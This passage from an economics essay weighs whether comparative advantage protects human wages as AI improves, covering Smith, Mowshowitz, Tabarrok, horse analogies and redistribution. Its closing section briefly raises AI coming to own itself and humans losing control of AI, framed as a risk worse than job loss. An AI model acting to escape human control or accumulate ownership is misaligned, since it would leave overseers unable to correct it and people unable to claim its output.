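
Smith's one piece of evidence about beginners comes from Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, who found that companies adopting more AI tend to hire more people, including at entry level. If AI were replacing juniors, it should show at these companies. However, a company that is doing well may both buy AI and hire, and other studies of adopters have found different results. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes one in which junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI. It also describes a Danish study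 that found the same pattern by age as in the United States, but no connection with whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI, which makes it harder to blame AI for the pattern.

Other evidence also points to causes older than ChatGPT. The OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) found a widening unemployment gap between young workers and everyone else across its member countries, but no evidence that AI was responsible, since the trend began before language models became popular. Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument from the Apollo economist Torsten Slok, who dates the divergence in graduate unemployment to April 2022. Both analyses cover young people or graduates in general, so they can't rule out an additional effect in occupations exposed to AI.

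The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures monthly, was last revised on October 21, 2026. It shows the decline for young workers in exposed occupations deepening, with faint signs of the same pattern up to age 34. It also reports men and women separately. Since November 2022, employment of young women has shrunk by 4.5% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 1.3% a year in the least exposed. In the past year it shrank in both groups, by 5.4% in the most exposed and 3.6% in the least exposed. Employment of young men in the past year shrank by 3.1% in the most exposed occupations and grew by 1.1% in the least exposed. The least exposed group has only about 6% of all workers in the sample, so its figures may be erratic.

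## Why he thinks comparative advantage does not protect wages

Mowshowitz's optimism in 2023 and his pessimism in 2026 are consistent because they describe two stages of one process. Employment can hold up for years while displaced workers move into the backlog of work he described in 2023. Employment falls once AI can do those jobs too, because the workers then can't find other work, however little they charge.

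Some economists deny that the second stage has to end badly. However capable AI becomes, people will be least far behind at some task, as Ben was with forms, and it may make sense to leave that task to them.

### Smith's case from scarce computing power

Noah Smith made this argument two years before his Labor Day post, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may someday do every task better than any person, but thinks most people might still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024.

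Smith borrows a textbook example in which a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but still employs one, because his own hours are limited and better spent making deals. Smith argues that AI has a similar limit, since every use of it takes computing power, which is finite at any moment. Human brains don't use any of that computing power. In his example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value doing a doctor's one-hour appointment, or $2,000 doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 from the appointment. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If they swap, it is $1,000 plus whatever the doctor produces as an engineer, which is presumably very little.

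He adds that pay could rise a lot. If output per person reached $10 million a year, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

Smith claims only that this is possible. When he reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he complained that most people had taken it as a guarantee, and he restated his condition that something must limit AI without also limiting people. Computing power could be such a limit, but energy could not, because people need it too. If energy were all it took to make more AI, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith expects governments to prevent this by taxing those owners or limiting what data centers consume, and he now advocates some limit of that kind.

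He also thinks governments may not need to act, because chips are so hard to make. He cites Rock's law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Rock's law is weak evidence that computing will stay scarce, because newer factories also produce far more computing power, and the price of a calculation has fallen for decades while factories became more expensive.

### What an employer would pay

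An illustration, which is not Mowshowitz's own, shows why the scarcity matters. Suppose an hour of computing rents for *r* dollars and does as much of a job as a person does in *k* hours. Replacing one hour of the person's work then takes 1/*k* hours of computing and costs *r*/*k* dollars. An employer who can rent computing at that price has no reason to pay the person more than that per hour.

| Rent for an hour of computing (*r*) | Hours of human work it does (*k*) | Most an employer would pay per hour (*r*/*k*) |
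|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 | $50 |
| $2 | 20 | $0.10 |

The person has a comparative advantage in both cases, as long as AI's lead is bigger in some tasks than in others. But only the first case pays enough to live on. In the second, the person earns 80 cents for eight hours of work.

The same arithmetic applies to Smith's doctor. The computing is worth $2,000 an hour in its best use and does five times as much doctoring as she does, so the ceiling on her pay is $400 an hour. Her appointment is worth $200, so the AI doesn't undercut her. If the supply of computing grew enough to lower its rental price to $100 an hour, the ceiling would fall to $20, even though she would still have a comparative advantage in medicine.

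Smith anticipated the objection that computing will become cheap. He replied that more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more AI, and this demand keeps raising the opportunity cost of using it on minor tasks. He is right that the opportunity cost never reaches zero, but the rent on computing stays high only if suppliers can't keep up with demand. If they can add capacity whenever the rent exceeds the cost of building it, competition will push the rent down toward that cost, however rich the customers are. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) describes a model by Restrepo with this result, in which wages converge to the cost of the computing that can replicate a person's skills.

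### The exchange with Tabarrok

Mowshowitz set out his own objection in January 2025, in reply to *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* by Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress. Tabarrok (2025) argued that workers have received 50% to 60% of output for at least 200 years, although machines took over almost everything people did for a living in 1800. He added that low-skilled workers' incomes rose in the same period, even though growing populations and better communications made them compete with huge numbers of people who were better at every task. He credited comparative advantage, since a skilled worker on an assembly line can't also teach at a university.

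However, skilled people won't work for less than they need to live on, which limits how far they can undercut anyone else. An AI can rent for much less than that.

In *AI #99* (2025), Mowshowitz responded to a short version of the argument, which Tabarrok had posted as a thread. He liked it and called it "within its bounds valid". He agreed that if people can own property, trade and live in reasonable conditions, the labor of at least a good number of them will keep some value even if AIs are better at everything. He doubted that this would be true of everyone, because employers already wouldn't hire some workers even for $0.

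Mowshowitz objected that the value of human labor need not be "all that much higher than $0", while a worker has costs to cover. Someone has to find the worker and arrange the job, and the worker needs food, shelter and other necessities for a whole life, including the years when they can't work. He saw no reason to expect wages to reach even the level described by the Iron Law of Wages, an old doctrine that pay tends toward bare subsistence.

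He also argued that AI can use many of the same resources that keep people alive. He extended a familiar line about AI and extinction, "you are made of atoms it can use for something else", from people's bodies to what they consume. This addresses a gap in his 2023 argument, in which he expected the cost of living to fall along with pay. AI may make most goods cheaper, but growing food takes land and energy. If the owners of AI can earn more from the same land and energy, they can outbid farmers, and food may not get cheap enough for people to live on very low wages.

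Mowshowitz quoted an estimate of those wages by the researcher known as Davidad. Davidad suggested that in 10 to 20 years, the price of an hour of nonphysical work might be no more than £0.10 (£0.08 for a chip and £0.02 for a solar panel) plus the rent on 0.2 square meters of arid land. At that price, a person would earn about £4 for a 40-hour week. The estimate is rough and leaves out physical work, which might pay better while robots are expensive.

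Mowshowitz also drew on Seb Krier's point that AI agents are easy to clone. People's work therefore stays valuable only if computing is too scarce for AI to do every worthwhile task. Mowshowitz added that this reasoning assumes fixed numbers of AIs and people, which is a mistake if the same resources can support either. A LessWrong reader later estimated that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes.

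### The comparison with horses

Mowshowitz cites horses as a precedent. He wrote that the benefit of keeping most of them fell below the cost, and their number "fell off a cliff". According to the economist Brian Albrecht's *You are not a horse*, the United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million by 1920, but only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms in 1960.

For eighty years, steam engines made horses' work more valuable. Horses declined once engines could do nearly all of that work. The long rise matters as much as the fall, because anyone who judged horses' prospects from employment figures in 1910 would have been reassured. Albrecht rejects the comparison with people, partly because horses basically had one job. He argues that it takes several more steps to get from "AI can do what humans do" to "humans become obsolete".

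*Learning more from horse employment history*, a LessWrong post, reports that a horse's daily upkeep came to exceed the value of its work even though feed became cheaper. A reader wondered how this was possible, since tractors should have lowered the price of feed as well as the value of plowing. One explanation, from Smith's essay, is that people's time and urban land for stables were scarce and had more profitable uses.

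Tabarrok answered the comparison with horses in *What About The Horses?* (February 2025). He wrote that Mowshowitz basically agreed with his literal claim but thought labor might be worth less than the cost of subsistence. Tabarrok gave three reasons why people would do better than horses.

Tabarrok's first reason is that engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything, while AI's lead over people varies by task. An AI might replace 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. People can then specialize where they are least far behind, and the more AIs there are, the more an extra person adds to output. But this doesn't remove the ceiling on pay. If the computing to run that AI rents for $2 an hour, a person could earn at most 0.2 cents an hour as a software engineer and $1 as an economist. Tabarrok concedes that producing more doesn't guarantee higher wages, because the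 price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises.

A reader of *What About The Horses* on LessWrong made the same objection in terms of energy. A human runs on about 100 watts. If an AI that is twice as good as the best economist needs only 10 watts, the power that sustains one economist could run ten AIs, which would do the work of twenty economists. The reader called the 100 watts a "biologically-imposed minimum wage". The economist Ben Golub objected that this is a cost, not a minimum wage. Another reader replied that it has the same effect, since people with no other income can't accept less without starving.

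Tabarrok's second reason is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. Farmers still earn a good living even though food is cheap, because they can drive tractors. This is true and important as long as the tractor needs a driver. If AI can drive it too, a better tractor raises output but may not raise anyone's wage.

His third reason is that people own the AIs and will spend much of the new wealth on things that other people make, whereas horses had no such customers. This is the most promising of the three because it doesn't require people to keep up with AI, but it depends on what the owners want to buy.

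### The dispute over David Oks's essay

The argument resumed in February 2026, when David Oks published an essay telling ordinary people not to worry about AI and jobs. *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job* quotes his argument that it makes sense to keep employing people, even when AI is better at every task, as long as people and AI together produce more than AI alone. Mowshowitz's reply to Tabarrok suggests that this test is incomplete, because adding a person may increase output by less than the person consumes, or by less than another AI would with the same resources.

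A reply on LessWrong, *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026), objects that comparative advantage does not predict how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who gets the gains. It gives the example of manufacturing, where world output kept growing as production moved to China and other cheap locations, but many American factory workers never recovered.

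Oks also pointed out that organizations are full of human bottlenecks, which slow the replacement of workers even when the technology is ready. The reply calls this the strongest part of his essay and expects it to hold until about 2029, but much less in the early 2030s, when new companies built around AI could compete with firms that are slow to change. Oks expected people to invent new jobs, as they always have. The reply accepts the history but notes that workers displaced by machines used to move into more cognitive work, which AI is now automating.

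The dispute is therefore partly about timing. Bottlenecks can protect wages for years without protecting them permanently, which is compatible with Mowshowitz's two stages.

### Customers who want a person

The wage ceiling doesn't apply where customers insist on a human. If a patient wants a human therapist, an AI can't do the job at any price. *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation* lists therapists and sports coaches among the roles where a person's presence is valuable in itself, and predicts some lasting distrust of machines that imitate empathy. Similarly, top chess players still make a living even though engines beat every human player.

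This reply has some support in theory. Smith cites a model by Korinek and Suh in which wages grow without limit if a few tasks remain that only people can do. If machines take over the last of these tasks, people go from complementing the machines to being a poor substitute for them, and wages collapse suddenly, though not to zero. A small amount of protected work could therefore make an enormous difference to wages.

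But the model doesn't show that customers will care enough. Mowshowitz was unimpressed when Ozimek used musicians and travel agents to make a similar case. Charles Dillon, in *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, expects some jobs in entertainment, sport and companionship to survive, but notes that people also still keep horses for entertainment, though far fewer than before. If millions of displaced workers compete for the protected jobs, they could drive down the pay even if AI does none of that work.

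Tabarrok doesn't want to rely on this kind of demand either. He thinks that legal barriers to AI and a taste for handmade goods will help wages, but that people would keep their economic value without them.

### Redistribution and control

Mowshowitz agrees with Smith that people could live on something other than wages if wages don't cover subsistence. In *AI #99* he wrote that a society with so much automation would be "vastly wealthier" and could afford a lot of redistribution, possibly by reserving "fake or real jobs" for people and paying them more than the market would. He added that "the price is still the price", since none of this changes what the labor is worth.

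How much redistribution people would need depends on growth as well as wages. The economist Alex Tabarrok works through several cases in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026). If AI makes the economy more than twice as large, labor's share of income can fall from 60% to 28% without reducing workers' total earnings. In a pessimistic case, with annual growth of only 2.1%, labor's share falls to 56.6% and workers would need a transfer of 2.7% of GDP. Mowshowitz fears a much worse outcome than either case. If labor's share fell almost to zero in the larger economy, replacing the lost income would take about 28% of GDP every year.

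Sharing out the remaining work would not be enough if wages fell very low. Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026) points out that 40% unemployment and a three-day week mean the same number of working hours, so whether the result is a catastrophe or a wonderland depends on distribution. This is a good argument when an hour's work still pays well, but at ten cents an hour, a three-day week would leave everyone poor unless they had other income.

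Smith and Mowshowitz differ more about whether governments will be able to act. Smith can imagine a few AI owners and their robot armies overthrowing governments, but thinks it unlikely. He also worries that AI might come to own itself, in which case the profits would no longer go to people. Mowshowitz thinks everything else depends on humans keeping control. He wrote that he is "not against all this automation", provided that people manage it "while retaining control and doing sufficient redistribution".

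He clearly considers losing control of AI a bigger problem than losing jobs, though he does not rank them numerically. A society that keeps control can still pay people who have no jobs, but without control it may have no way to make AI share anything. In the same roundup he complained that the world was unprepared even for the "mundane" effects of present AI, and said this was "in addition to" the existential risk from more capable systems.
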